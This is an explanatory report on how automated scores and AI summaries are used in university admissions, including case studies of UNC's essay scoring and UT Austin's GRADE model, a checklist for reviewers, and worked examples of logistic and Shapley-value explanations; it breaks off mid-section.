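# When admissions staff cannot explain an applicant's automated score

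## How software scores applicants and what reviewers see

In automated scoring for university admissions, software gives an application a number, a band or a written summary before a person judges it. Universities have adopted it largely because they receive so many applications. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the university received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, about 10 percent more than a year earlier, and added software to its essay review to keep pace. Many selective universities practise holistic review, judging each application as a whole and in context, without a fixed formula. Their reviewers (the staff and faculty who read applications and recommend or make decisions) see the software's output but may know very little about how the software produced it.

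An applicant uploads essays and a list of activities, and their school sends a transcript and letters of recommendation. Software first turns the transcript into data. Florida State University's *New Transcript Automation Form Streamlines Data Input* (2026) describes a tool that analyses an incoming transcript and maps its contents to the right fields in the student's record. A model then computes a score for the applicant or for part of the application. The score may be a number, a decile (a tenth of the pool) or a tier. The model's inputs are called features. Each feature is one piece of information about the applicant in the form the model receives it, such as a grade average on a four-point scale. The model's target is what its builders trained it to predict. The office's system displays the score beside the essays and letters, and may also rank the pool by score. A reviewer then opens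 the file, sees the score, reads some or all of the rest and makes a recommendation.

Even a very simple model loses information when it combines an applicant's marks into one score. Suppose a model gives grades a weight of 0.6 and the essay a weight of 0.4, with both marked out of 10. An applicant with 9 for grades and 5 for the essay gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4. Another, with 7 for grades and 8 for the essay, also gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4. A reviewer who sees only 7.4 can't tell the strong student with a weak essay from the good writer with middling grades, and real models combine many more than two features.

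A reviewer has a knowledge gap when they lack information they need about how a score was made or should be used. Some gaps exist only because nobody passed the information on. Others come from opacity, a property of the scoring process that prevents people from finding out how it produced an output.

### Four kinds of output

Two scores can look the same on a screen and have quite different targets, so the target is the first thing to establish.

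To predict admission, developers fit a model to the files of earlier applicants and the record of who got in. The model then estimates how likely the office would be to admit someone new. The trade publication Higher Ed Dive reported in 2023 that computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin had used a home-made system of this type, called GRADE, for graduate admissions. An article from the University of Southern California describes experiments at Georgia Tech with machine learning that replicates admissions decisions. The reviewer sees a probability or a band, but not the years of decisions behind it or the policies that committees followed in those years. A high number means that the applicant resembles people the office used to admit, not necessarily that the applicant will do well. Predictions of how well applicants will do are much harder to test because, as New York University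 computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told Higher Ed Dive, a university doesn't know how the people it turned down would have done.

Enrollment offices produce a similar-looking number to predict yield, which is how many students will put down a deposit and enroll. *The Automation of Admissions* (2021), from the Washington think tank New America, lists test scores, grades, zip codes and campus tours among the data used in such models. A reviewer who mistook a yield prediction of 0.8 for a measure of merit would be rewarding the applicant for visiting campus.

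Essay-scoring software is built to predict the marks that people gave to earlier essays. Virginia Tech's model, which produces a mark to compare with a human reader's, is the best-known current example. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill also scored essays for writing quality, but CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* reports that it has since reversed course. Reviewers see a number on the same scale a colleague would use, so it's easy to treat it as a colleague's opinion. They aren't shown which properties of the text affected the number, or how closely the original markers agreed with one another. If those markers were too easily swayed by polished vocabulary, a model that predicts their marks well will probably give higher marks for it too.

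Some vendors go beyond marking essays and infer applicants' personality traits. Student Select, which sells prediction software to universities, looks for signs of these traits in essays and recorded interviews. For example, its chief technology officer, Will Rose, told Higher Ed Dive that an applicant who uses the word "flexibility" in answer to a particular interview question may be showing "openness to experience". A reviewer who sees only the trait's name cannot tell how slight the evidence for it may be.

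Student Select's main product uses a university's admissions rubric and historical data to sort applicants into three tiers by their likelihood of admission. A tier is still a prediction of admission, but it leaves out most of the detail in a probability. If the cut-offs were 0.70 and 0.40 (invented figures), applicants at 0.71 and 0.69 would land in different tiers despite their nearly equal scores, while applicants at 0.69 and 0.41 would share a tier. The reviewer sees the tier label, but the probability, the cut-offs and the name of whoever chose them may all be kept elsewhere.

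Unlike the software's other outputs, a generated summary contains no number and predicts nothing about the applicant. A language model writes it from the applicant's file, as a paragraph or a list. Associated Press reporter Gecker (2025) writes in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that Stony Brook University in New York has been testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters. Richard Beatty, who oversees enrollment there, hopes they will draw attention to circumstances such as a serious illness or the death of a parent. The University of San Francisco has signed a contract with CollegeVine for summaries that also flag possible gaps in transcripts, according to *USF set to analyze prospective students’ applications with AI*, in which the conservative activist outlet Campus Reform relays reporting from the San Francisco Examiner.

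Summaries should be considered alongside scores because reviewers can rely on them in the same way. The particular danger of a summary is that it may omit something important. If a letter mentions the death of an applicant's parent and the software leaves it out, the reviewer sees a fluent paragraph with no sign that anything is missing. The reviewer would have to read the original letter to find out, and reading every letter takes up the time the summaries were supposed to save.

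### Three uses of a score

The same score can affect decisions very differently depending on where in the process an office uses it. Some offices might use it only to set the reading order. Student Select's tiers work partly this way, since admissions officers can approve applicants in the top tier more quickly and staff still review everyone else. When the score only sets the order, the person reading a file doesn't need to know much about the features behind it, but does need to know whether the file's place in the queue is supposed to count as evidence. Somebody in the office also has to know what happens to files at the bottom of the list. If reviewers have committed most of the places or are worn out by the time they reach the last thousand files, the ranking has in effect determined the outcome for some of those applicants.

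Individual reviewers have the hardest task when a score informs their judgment, because they have to decide how much weight to give it. To do that, they need some knowledge of the target, of how often the score is wrong for applicants with unusual files, and of what the score already includes. Suppose a reviewer uses the earlier model, which puts a weight of 0.6 on grades and 0.4 on the essay. If the reviewer gives half the weight to the model's score and half to the transcript, grades get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 of the total weight and the essay gets only 0.2, though the reviewer may believe the two are in balance. Stoyanovich worries that admissions staff may lack the training for this. She said a person needs some background to say "I am the decision-maker here" and then accept a recommendation or contest it.

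Edith Cowan University in Australia says it wants software to make admissions offers with no human involvement, though it has set no timeline. iTnews' *Edith Cowan University is building AI into its admissions process* describes a system for around 70,000 applications a year. The system compares each applicant's documents and records with the published entry requirements for a course, then produces a recommendation that shows how the evidence relates to those requirements. Staff now review uncertain or complex cases.

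No reviewer checks an automatic offer, so the people who write the rule need to know in advance the error rate at the chosen threshold and exactly what sends a case to a person. Sending uncertain cases to an assessor is sensible, but it catches only the cases that the system marks as uncertain. A misread certificate that led to a confident wrong answer would not reach an assessor. Because the plan concerns offers, such an error would give an applicant a place, at least at first, rather than take one away.

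### Practice in the 2025–26 and 2026–27 cycles

Nearly all American universities that have publicly described their tools insist that people make the decisions. The software's role before that point varies a good deal.

Syracuse University, among the most prominent recent adopters, announced that generative AI would "conduct the first review" of transcripts in the 2026–27 cycle, Higher Ed Dive reported. The software converts grades to a uniform scale, gathers information about the applicant's high school and drafts a short summary that staff see attached to the application. Reviewers can also ask it questions about an applicant's packet. Syracuse tested the process on old applications after removing personal information. It says the admissions team will still review every application and will handle the later stages alone. The university did not immediately answer when Higher Ed Dive asked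 which software it would use.

Unlike a fixed score, the output of the question-answering tool depends on what the reviewer thinks to ask. Two reviewers can ask different questions about the same applicant and get different information, and neither will necessarily know what the other was told. The uniform grade scale is less conspicuous but may matter more. High schools grade in many ways, so a person or a program has to choose how to convert their grades, and a reviewer who compares two converted averages is relying on that choice.

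In late 2025 Georgia Tech was introducing a tool to read transfer students' college transcripts, a task that had required staff to type in every course. Gecker reported that the university hoped to extend this to all high school transcripts. It was also testing a tool to identify low-income students who qualify for federal Pell Grants without realising it. In September 2026 the university announced that it would use AI at several "pain points" in admissions. Higher Ed Dive describes the current uses as help with transcripts and credit transfers.

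That description may be too narrow. In *Behind the Algorithm*, a session at a conference of the education technology association EDUCAUSE, Pacheco (2026) presented Georgia Tech and Virginia Tech as having put AI tools into their "application reading process". Applicants could not have learned much about this from Georgia Tech's *Application Review Process*. As it stood in April 2026, it described the holistic review and included a statement on AI, but the statement covered only applicants' use of it.

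At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), the software produces evidence for reviewers. Applicants who submit a research project upload it to VIVA, a tool from the company InitialView. An artificial voice then interviews them about the work on video, and faculty and admissions officers review the recording. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* reports that roughly 10 percent of early applicants went through this in autumn 2025. According to the company's own *Viva VIVA!*, the system generates its questions from the applicant's paper, and admissions officers receive an annotated video with the research. Applicants pay $22 but can get fee waivers.

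A reviewer who can watch the answers is in a much better position than one who gets only a number for "authenticity". But InitialView acknowledges that most students who struggle through the interview don't send it to admissions offices, and considers this a merit. Reviewers therefore mainly see the interviews that went well, and can't judge from those how hard the questions are or which students struggle with them. Ashley Pallie, Caltech's dean of undergraduate admissions, told the Los Angeles Times that the university was planning to expand its use of AI in admissions in 2026. But she does not expect a bot to replace professional essay readers any time soon. She told CNN that there is no perfect formula for choosing the right students and that people need to read the applications.

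The University of Pennsylvania states that it uses AI in admissions for work that is "administrative rather than evaluative". The statement appears on a Penn Admissions web page, *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process*, which The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) dates to early August. The permitted uses are checking that an application is complete and accurate, making the interpretation of transcripts and grading scales consistent, helping with a preliminary review of transfer credit, and processing documents. A staff member confirms each outcome before it affects a file.

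Penn's statement is clearer than most, but interpreting grading scales seems out of place on its list. Interpreting a scale means deciding what a grade is worth, which directly affects the evaluation. Syracuse's uniform scale serves much the same purpose, and the university calls it part of a "first review". In Penn's defence, a person with the transcript and the school's grading policy can check a conversion in a few minutes, while nobody can check an essay mark that way. It may be better to distinguish between outputs that staff can verify and outputs that they can't, though even that distinction depends on whether the person who confirms the outcome actually checks it.

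Several large institutions keep software out of selection altogether, even though high application volume evidently makes scoring software attractive. The University of California campuses and USC use only human readers. According to the Los Angeles Times, UCLA has more than 145,000 first-year applicants and over 300 readers, and two people evaluate each applicant. That is close to a thousand evaluations per reader. The University of Michigan received over 115,000 undergraduate applications for autumn 2026 and hires 125 to 150 part-time readers to help with the essays. Its business school's admissions director put the cost at $500,000 a year in Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. That is a little over four dollars an application.

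### How many offices use such software

The most widely repeated figure, that half of admissions offices use AI, deserves very little weight. It comes from a small 2023 survey in which some respondents were not admissions officers, and it predates most of the tools described above.

A better count is hard to find. Ruby Bhattacharya, who chairs the admission practices committee of the National Association for College Admission Counseling, told Gecker that the practice is too new for anyone to gauge its prevalence easily. Entrepreneur's *Colleges Are Automating Admissions, but Their Most Time-Consuming Work Is Still Manual* describes a newer online survey by EDMO, a vendor of admissions automation. Of the 40 leaders at American colleges who were surveyed, five (12.5 percent) reported automating the evaluation of transcripts and credits. There is no reason to assume the 40 were a random sample,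 but even if they were, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 26 percent. The question was also about transcripts and credits, so the answer gives no estimate of how many offices score applicants.

Whether an admissions office says it uses AI can depend on what the person answering takes "using AI" to mean. A University of Georgia official told a conference in 2026 that the institution does not use AI to review applications. Yet its admissions office has used AI since March 2025 to scan 25,000 transcripts a year into the student information system, as Howarth (2025) reported for the local public radio station WUGA. The tool does not handle essays or letters, so both statements can be true. If a survey asked only whether the office uses AI, Georgia's answer could be yes or no, depending on who filled in the form.

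## Finding out what reviewers have not been told

Colleagues in the same office can describe its software differently, so a reviewer who wants to understand a score shouldn't rely on just one of them. It's better to list the questions that anyone using the score should be able to answer, then try to answer them. An office has to do this only once for each score, so even a busy one can manage it.

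The reviewer starts with a score shown on the screen and writes down which company or team produces it, which may not be the supplier of the program that displays it. They then answer the seven questions below and note whether each answer came from a document, a colleague or a guess. A second reviewer does the same separately. Each blank, guess or disagreement between the two reviewers is a knowledge gap.

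1. What is the target? A reviewer who mistakes a prediction of essay marks for a prediction of success at university will give it weight where it has no bearing, for example by letting a high score offset weak preparation in mathematics.

2. Whose past judgments trained the model, and when? If the model learned from the office's own markers, its agreement with the office's usual view isn't independent confirmation of that view, though a reviewer could easily take it that way. The date matters because applicants change how they write and what they submit.

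3. Which features go in? Without the list, a reviewer may give credit twice for the same thing. Suppose the model adds 0.002 of a point for every word (an invented weight). An essay of 650 words then scores 0.6 of a point more than an otherwise similar essay of 350 words. That could be enough to change a mark on a four-point scale, even before the reviewer gives the longer essay credit for its detail.

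4. Which parts of the file never go into the model? Here the danger is that nobody gives credit at all. A reviewer may assume that the score already allows for a high school with no advanced courses, and so make no allowance for it. If the model had no information about the school, the applicant gets no allowance from either.

5. How uncertain is the score? Reviewers who don't know will treat small differences as real, and a vague assurance can mislead them further. A vendor might claim that its marks fall within one point of a human's 90 percent of the time. On a scale of one to four, software that gave every essay a 2 could make the same claim if only a tenth of the essays deserved a 4.

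6. What is the score for? If one reviewer uses it to check their own mark and another uses it in place of a mark, the outcome for an applicant depends partly on who opens the file.

7. Who can change it? A reviewer who spots an obvious mistake may write a comment and move on, unaware that the office ranks applicants by the stored number and that nobody reads the comments at that stage.

### Why the answers are missing

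An admissions office can waste a lot of effort on a gap in what reviewers know if it misjudges the cause. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three kinds of opacity in software that classifies and ranks, from spam filters to credit scoring. A company or government may keep the workings secret. People may lack the technical skill to understand the workings even when they can inspect them. And a machine-learning model may be so large and intricate that not even the people who built it can follow it.

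When an admissions scoring method is kept secret, it is usually because the vendor regards it as a trade secret, and training reviewers can't change that. The university has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can require disclosure as a condition of purchase. It may also be able to arrange for an outside expert to inspect the model in confidence. But trade secrecy is a poor reason to leave most of the seven questions unanswered, because a vendor can tell reviewers what the score is meant to predict, what data it uses and how often it is wrong without revealing the formula.

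When reviewers lack technical skill, more disclosure can make matters worse. A vendor's manual may report the model's accuracy as a "quadratic weighted kappa" (a common statistic for agreement between two sets of marks), which most application readers won't understand. They need either some training or an explanation in plain language. For example, an office could tell them that the software gave a 2 to 15 of every 100 essays that the office's own readers marked 3 (an invented figure), and show them a few of those 15.

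Neither candour nor training removes a model's complexity. A model with 10 features has 45 pairs that might jointly affect the score. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and a model may also combine features in threes and fours. In a blog post, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) in the United States imagines an AI that admits everyone who uses the word "akin" in a personal statement, and points out that people wouldn't necessarily know. The university can choose a simpler model, or test the one it has by changing an input and seeing what happens to the score. Complexity mostly makes it hard to explain how the features combine. People chose the model's target and decided what the office would use it for, and those decisions can be explained even when the model is complex.

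There is also a fourth, organisational cause, which needs separate treatment because it can arise when none of Burrell's three is present. The vendor or the university's data team knows the answer, would happily give it and could put it in plain English, but it never reaches the person reading the file. A part-time reader who joins for one season is especially likely to miss a presentation that the data team gave two years earlier. The remedy is cheap. Someone writes the answers down, puts them where reviewers see the score, gives the name of a person to ask and updates the note when the model changes. (A later section deals with what documentation an office should insist on before it uses a score at all.)

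A reviewer can often identify the cause by taking the unanswered question to the data team and then to the vendor. If someone answers right away, the problem was organisational. If the vendor understands the question but declines to answer, the cause is secrecy. If the engineers can't answer, the cause is probably complexity. If the reviewer gets an answer but can't use it, the office needs to provide training or a plainer explanation. A gap may have several of these causes.

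Some reviewers, such as those at Syracuse, can ask a language model about an applicant's file. Asking it how it works would be a mistake, because it can give a plausible answer whether or not that answer is true.

Burrell also thought no single remedy would be enough. In a passage quoted by DataEthics, a website about data ethics, she recommends some combination of regulation or audits, more transparent alternatives such as open-source software, public education, and efforts to sensitise the people who write the code. She says the right mix depends on the setting.

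### The essay score at Chapel Hill

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) is an unusually good test of the seven questions because its student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, obtained internal documents about its essay scores. The newspaper broke the story in January 2025 with *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how*, which drew on the admissions office's 2022–23 guidelines for readers. According to those guidelines, a computer-generated essay score appeared on the readers' dashboard in Slate, a widely used admissions platform. The university would not tell the newspaper how the tool worked.

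Slate also offers a feature called Reader AI, which summarises essays and recommendation letters. The Daily Tar Heel's editorial *The admissions process is compromised by AI and the Board of Trustees* (2025) wrongly identified Reader AI as the program that scored the essays. In the newspaper's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025), the university named the supplier as Measurement Incorporated, whose scoring engine is called Project Essay Grade (PEG). A new reviewer looking at the same dashboard could easily have made the same mistake. Anyone who then looked up Reader AI would have been reading about the wrong company and a tool with a different purpose.

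The fullest account of how UNC came to use PEG is The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). In a February 2018 pilot, Measurement Incorporated rescored essays that the admissions office had already marked. After a second pilot in March 2019, UNC approved the model it went on to use, which gives each essay one overall mark from one to four. The newspaper calls this "holistic" scoring, a standard term for this kind of essay marking that is unrelated to holistic review. UNC sent the essays to the company without identifying information and got the scores back. For 2024–25 it budgeted at most $53,000 for the service, or about 73 cents for each of the 73,000 applications it had received in the previous cycle.

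PEG predicts an essay's mark rather than reading the essay as a person would. In a paper on the technology, Corey Palermo, the company's chief strategy officer, explained that the engine matches characteristics of an essay with the marks that human graders have given, and uses those comparisons to make its prediction. He likened this to Netflix using subscribers' viewing habits to make recommendations.

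Accounts differ on whose marks the scoring model learned from. Rachelle Feldman, UNC's vice provost for enrollment, said the university had used marks from its strongest evaluators. Measurement Incorporated says on its website that the marks came from the company's own most accurate raters. Both could be right if the website describes the standard product and UNC paid for its own model. In that case, reviewers who had read only the website would have been wrong about whose preferences the score reflected. They would also need to know how UNC identified its strongest evaluators. If it chose the people who agreed with one another most often, the model may have learned a preference they all shared.

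The 2022–23 guidelines gave reviewers a fair amount of help. They listed what the score was supposed to reflect: word choice, sentence structure, sentence variability, vocabulary, grammar, punctuation, length "and more". They also sensibly noted that the score could give an idea of the writing quality, but that reading the essays in full would give a more accurate one. Length is an odd item to include, because a long essay isn't necessarily well written, and Jared Rosenberg, the director of undergraduate admissions, said that UNC had picked the company to assess only mechanics, complexity and grammar. The tool was supposed to ignore content, but it may have given higher scores to applicants who had more to say.

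UNC's explanations of the score's purpose are harder to reconcile. In its proposal, Measurement Incorporated suggested using PEG either as a second reader or as the only reader of essay quality while staff assessed other things. Feldman said the main aim was to let evaluators concentrate on what mattered most and read essays for content, which fits the latter use. UNC's media office described the score as an extra data point that reviewers could use to validate their own scoring, which sounds much more like a second reader.

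A reviewer can't follow both accounts. To use PEG as a second reader, they must mark the quality of the writing themselves, preferably before looking at the score. If PEG is the only judge of writing, they should spend their time on something else. Feldman said readers could override a score they disagreed with, but a reviewer who had left the grammar to the software would have little basis for disagreeing.

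### Reversing decisions in January 2023

Feldman also said that UNC did not use the score to cut applicants in an initial round. She told The Daily Tar Heel that she didn't expect any applicant's outcome to depend "on that score alone". Aidan Hunt, a former student who used his right under federal law to see his admissions file in 2020, recalled a staff member telling him that the essay score was not that important.

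Presentations from 6 January 2023 give a different impression of how important the automated essay scores were. The Daily Tar Heel reported that the admissions office needed to move 175 global applicants from the waitlist or denial pool into the admit pool, 700 North Carolina residents out of the admit pool, and another 450 from the waitlist to denial. The presentations directed readers to pay attention to the essay scores, extracurricular activities and personal qualities when reversing decisions to meet these numbers.

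Feldman's statement and the presentations can both be accurate. A reviewer might have to remove one of two North Carolina residents from the admit pool. Both have the same ratings for grades, courses, activities and personal qualities, but one has an essay score of 3 and the other a 2. The reviewer keeps the applicant with the 3. The decision didn't rest on the score alone, because the reviewer considered everything else and found it equal, but swapping the scores would have reversed it. "Not on that score alone" is therefore a much weaker assurance than it sounds, and it is weakest for borderline applicants, whose files are hardest to separate on other grounds.

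How often this happened is unknown. The presentations listed other criteria too, and the university didn't answer the newspaper's question about the score's influence on final decisions. Feldman was speaking two years later, and practice may have changed by then. Still, the two sets of instructions were hard for readers to reconcile. The guidelines recommended reading the essays in full as a more accurate guide to an applicant's writing, but the presentations then pointed readers to the score at the stage when a small error could do the most harm. If the software gave the wrong mark to one essay in five (an invented rate) and the planned moves involved 1,325 different applicants, about 265 of them would have had a wrong score on file.

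The table runs the seven questions on the UNC case, using the documents and what the university and the company said publicly.

| Question | What the documents and statements supply | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | Marks that people gave to earlier essays, on a scale of one to four | Mostly; the instructions to those markers are missing |
| Whose judgments trained it, and when? | UNC's strongest evaluators, according to Feldman; UNC approved the model in 2019 | Partly; nothing on how UNC chose them |
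| Which features go in? | Seven named properties of the writing, "and more" | Partly; no weights and no complete list |
| What never goes in? | The applicant's identity and, according to Rosenberg, any evaluation of content | Partly; unclear whether PEG also scored the two short answers |
| How uncertain is the score? | Feldman's statement that it is generally more consistent than human scores | No |
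| What is it for? | A second reader, a replacement for marking the writing, and a factor in reversing decisions | Conflicting answers |
| Who can change it? | Readers may override it | Partly; nothing on whether an override changed the stored score |

The missing error rate is the most serious gap in the table. Feldman's remark about consistency doesn't fill it, because software can give an essay the same wrong mark every time. Complexity probably doesn't explain the gap, since the first pilot rescored essays that already had human marks and somebody could have counted how often the two marks matched. If anyone did, the reader guidelines should have included the figure. Reviewers at Virginia Tech at least know how much disagreement their office will tolerate. Gecker reports that a second person reads an essay there if the AI and the first reader differ by more than two points on a 12-point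 scale.

Disclosure alone would not have settled the conflict over what the score was for, because someone in charge also had to decide whether it was a second reader or a replacement, and tell everyone. There was a natural occasion to raise the matter in 2017–18, the year of the first pilot, when UNC's faculty advisory committee on admissions reviewed a detailed description of how the office evaluated candidates, according to a committee report from UNC (2019).

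UNC's reviewers may have known more than the newspaper could find out. The university describes them as extensively trained, and a trainer may well have explained in person what the guidelines left out. If so, the gaps in the table partly reflect what the public didn't know, rather than what reviewers didn't know. Applicants certainly knew less than reviewers. Anika Singh, whom UNC admitted in January 2025, learned that it used AI in its review only after she had her offer, and told The Daily Tar Heel she wished the university had been more open about it.

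After the criticism, UNC updated its admissions website to acknowledge that AI programs provided "data points" about applicants' Common Application essays and school transcripts. That wording was still there in early December 2025, when Holman (2025), in *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*, surveyed universities in the area for a local television station. The mention of transcripts raises all seven questions again for a second tool, which the newspaper's reports on PEG do not cover.

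By November 2026 UNC had dropped the automatic essay scores. CNN, citing the student newspaper, reports that a university spokesperson said the widespread use of AI writing tools had made the ratings less useful. CNN's report doesn't mention the transcript data, so UNC may still be using it.

A reviewer who knew when UNC had built the model could have anticipated the problem, although the stated reason did not concern reviewers' understanding of the score. PEG was trained on essays that teenagers wrote before ChatGPT existed, when clean grammar and a wide vocabulary were better evidence of an applicant's own ability. The software could keep measuring those properties just as accurately even as they became weaker evidence of that ability. Human markers face the same difficulty. Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical rating in the 2023–24 cycle, and its dean of admissions, Christoph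 Guttentag, told The Duke Chronicle (2024) that the reasons were generative AI and the use of admissions consultants. Duke still considers the essays when it reviews an application.

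## Working out what produced one applicant's score

A reviewer could answer all seven questions and still not know why an applicant got 3.6 rather than 4.2. How much anyone can find out depends mostly on the kind of model. The easiest kind to explain is a weighted sum, like the earlier model that combined grades and an essay mark. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model of this kind, called GRADE, for PhD applications from 2013 until about 2020. Few admissions scores are as well documented. GRADE's builders, a graduate student and a professor in the department, published almost everything about it except the weights.

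### How GRADE turned a file into a score

*GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a model trained on 1,467 applications from the previous four years to predict the admissions committee's decisions. The software first converted each application into 427 features.

The software turned an applicant's undergraduate average into a percentile, then recorded, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, whether it was below each of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and whether it was at or above each of them. An average at the 42nd percentile became 0011 1100, plus a ninth digit for missing grades. An average at the 58th percentile would get the same digits, but one at the 61st would not. The committee tended to care more about whether a test score was good enough than whether it was the best, and the bands let the model capture this. The model never received differences within a band, so no explanation of a GRADE score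 can involve them.

Applicants had attended 714 institutions, too many to give each its own yes-or-no feature, so the software gave every school a number based on how often the committee had admitted its applicants. Faculty also sorted universities into "elite", "good" and everything else. For letters of recommendation, the software pooled all of an applicant's letters, counted the words without regard to their order and compressed the counts into 50 numbers. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" tended to go with admission, and "good", "class" and "programming" with rejection. The builders also tried the statement of purpose but dropped it because it didn't improve the predictions.

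The model then multiplied each feature x by its weight w and added the results to get a total, z:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₂₇x₄₂₇

It converted z into a probability of admission with the logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives 50 percent, and a total of −1.5 gives 18 percent. Training finds the weights that best fit the past decisions. GRADE's training also added a penalty proportional to the size of every weight, so a feature got a nonzero weight only if it improved the predictions by more than the penalty. Only 58 of the 427 features ended up with one. The applicant's last school was among the most heavily weighted, along with undergraduate grades and the quantitative part of the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. Graduate-school grades got a weight of zero.

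Some of the weights are easy to misread as signs of a weaker candidate. Applicants in machine learning and robotics had a lower predicted chance of admission, other things being equal, because so many good people applied in those areas.

GRADE ranked each applicant against all past and present applicants, converted the rank to the committee's usual scale of 0 to 5, and showed reviewers that number instead of the probability. Someone ahead of 78.8 percent of the pool got 4.0, and someone ahead of 49.5 percent got 3.5. A 3.5 therefore meant a middling applicant to a program that admitted about one in six, even though 3.5 out of 5 looks like 70 percent.

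Waters and Miikkulainen also listed what the features left out, which included publications, fellowships and awards, the identity and standing of the letter writers, and the applicant's undergraduate subject. They had no reliable way to extract these automatically. Reviewers received the list and were told to pay particular attention to those parts of the file. GRADE's scores differed most from the reviewers' for applicants whom GRADE scored between 1 and 2 and reviewers scored between 2 and 4. The builders suspected that missing information, such as publications, was the cause.

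### A strong school, on the evidence of five people

GRADE put a short comment next to each score, listing the applicant's two strongest and two weakest points. To measure the strength of the applicant's school, for example, the software replaced it with the school of each applicant in the new pool and averaged the resulting probabilities. The strength was the applicant's actual probability minus that average.

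The method is sensible, but a comment this short leaves out a lot. The calculation below applies GRADE's real formula for schools to invented numbers, and ignores the faculty's "elite" and "good" lists.

Suppose the builders start every school off with the equivalent of one admission and nine rejections. (In statistical terms, the prior is Beta(1,9).) This stops the model from drawing wild conclusions about schools it has barely seen. Five people have applied from one small college, and the committee admitted two of them. Adding these to the starting values gives 3 admissions and 12 rejections. The school's feature is its estimated log odds of admission, digamma(3) − digamma(12). Digamma is a standard function that behaves much like a logarithm, and for whole numbers the difference reduces to a sum of fractions:

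−(1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/11) = −1.52

For a school with no past applicants, the feature is digamma(1) − digamma(9):

−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) = −2.72

Suppose an applicant from the unseen school has a total z of −1.5, which gives a predicted chance of 18 percent. If the school feature has a weight of 0.8, the same file from the small college has a total of −1.5 + 0.8 × (2.72 − 1.52) = −0.54, which gives a predicted chance of 37 percent, about double.

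The reviewer sees the college listed as a strength and naturally reads it as "strong institution", but can't tell from the comment that the claim is based on five people. If the committee had admitted only one of the five, the applicant's chance would be 27 percent, and if it had admitted three, 45 percent. A different decision on one past applicant would change this applicant's chance by eight to ten percentage points.

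GRADE's formula does discount success rates based on few applicants. A university with 200 admissions from 500 applicants has the same 40 percent success rate, but its feature would be −0.43 and the applicant's chance would be 58 percent. GRADE's reviewers were also told to look for unusual home institutions themselves. But the discount affects only the size of the number, and a reviewer who reads "strong" can't tell how much evidence is behind it.

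The comment also depends on who else applied, even if the applicant, the college and the predicted chance stay the same. If four-fifths of this year's pool came from unseen schools and the rest from the large university, swapping schools would give an average of 26 percent, and the small college would count as a strength, adding 11 points. If the pool were split evenly between the two, the average would be 38 percent and the college would count as a slight weakness.

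### What the department gained and why it stopped

GRADE saved the committee a lot of time. In 2011, without GRADE, the committee did 1,125 reviews of 545 files. In 2013, with GRADE, the committee did 362 full reviews for 588 files. Only the 148 applicants with middling scores automatically got a full review. For the 27 at the top and the 413 at the bottom, a reviewer checked the score, which took about a fifth as long as a full review, and did a full review only if they disagreed with the score.

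Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that the whole process took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74 percent. That estimate excludes 150 extra reviews by committee members who ignored the chair's instructions. At the reported average of 20 minutes each, those reviews took another 50 hours, and including them reduces the saving to about 64 percent.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. GRADE predicted 87.1 percent of the 2013 decisions correctly, but as its builders pointed out, rejecting everyone would have been right 84.4 percent of the time. It was much better at spotting clear rejections than at separating the applicants in the middle. The committee could also see GRADE's scores in 2013, so its decisions weren't an independent test of them. (A later section deals with how much a visible score sways reviewers.)

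Few people outside the department had heard of GRADE until its builders gave a talk to physicists at the University of Maryland in December 2020. Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics, had criticised it on Twitter the day before. Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland department, objected that a model trained to copy a committee would also copy its biases.

In The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), Miikkulainen replied that he and Waters had tried adding gender and ethnic origin as features, and that the model had given both a weight of zero. He took this to mean that reviewers had not used either.

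The penalty weakens that inference, because it gives a feature zero weight when the feature adds too little to what the others already provide. Critics told the trade publication Inside Higher Ed that recommenders describe women and men in different words, and that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. If the letters and the school already carried most of the information about gender or race, the model could reproduce a biased pattern while giving gender and race no weight. Miikkulainen's experiment neither rules this out nor shows that it happened, and there seems to be no published check of GRADE's effects on different groups.

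Musthafa also said that GRADE threw out the letters and personal statements that let applicants make up for poor grades. That was true of the statement of purpose, which had no effect on the score, but GRADE did use the letters, though only as word counts. The paper also doesn't mention the statement among the things a reviewer should look at when checking a low-scoring file.

The university gave two reasons for ending GRADE. On the day of the talk, the department tweeted that it had phased the system out because it knew the system could encode bias. A spokesperson later told both publications that changes in the data and software had made GRADE too hard to maintain. Both may be true, but the second is the university's considered answer.

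### Sharing out a score among features

GRADE was unusually easy to explain because most of its features had the same effect on z in every file. Many other models don't have fixed weights. A common type, boosted trees, consists of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions and assigns them a number. Each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up the numbers. The effect of good letters may therefore depend on the grades, the school and the answers to dozens of other questions.

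The usual way to explain one prediction from such a model is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. An invented model with two features shows how the division works. A quarter of the pool falls into each row.

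| Grades | Letters | Predicted chance of admission |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 60% |
| Strong | Weak | 20% |
| Weak | Strong | 10% |
| Weak | Weak | 10% |

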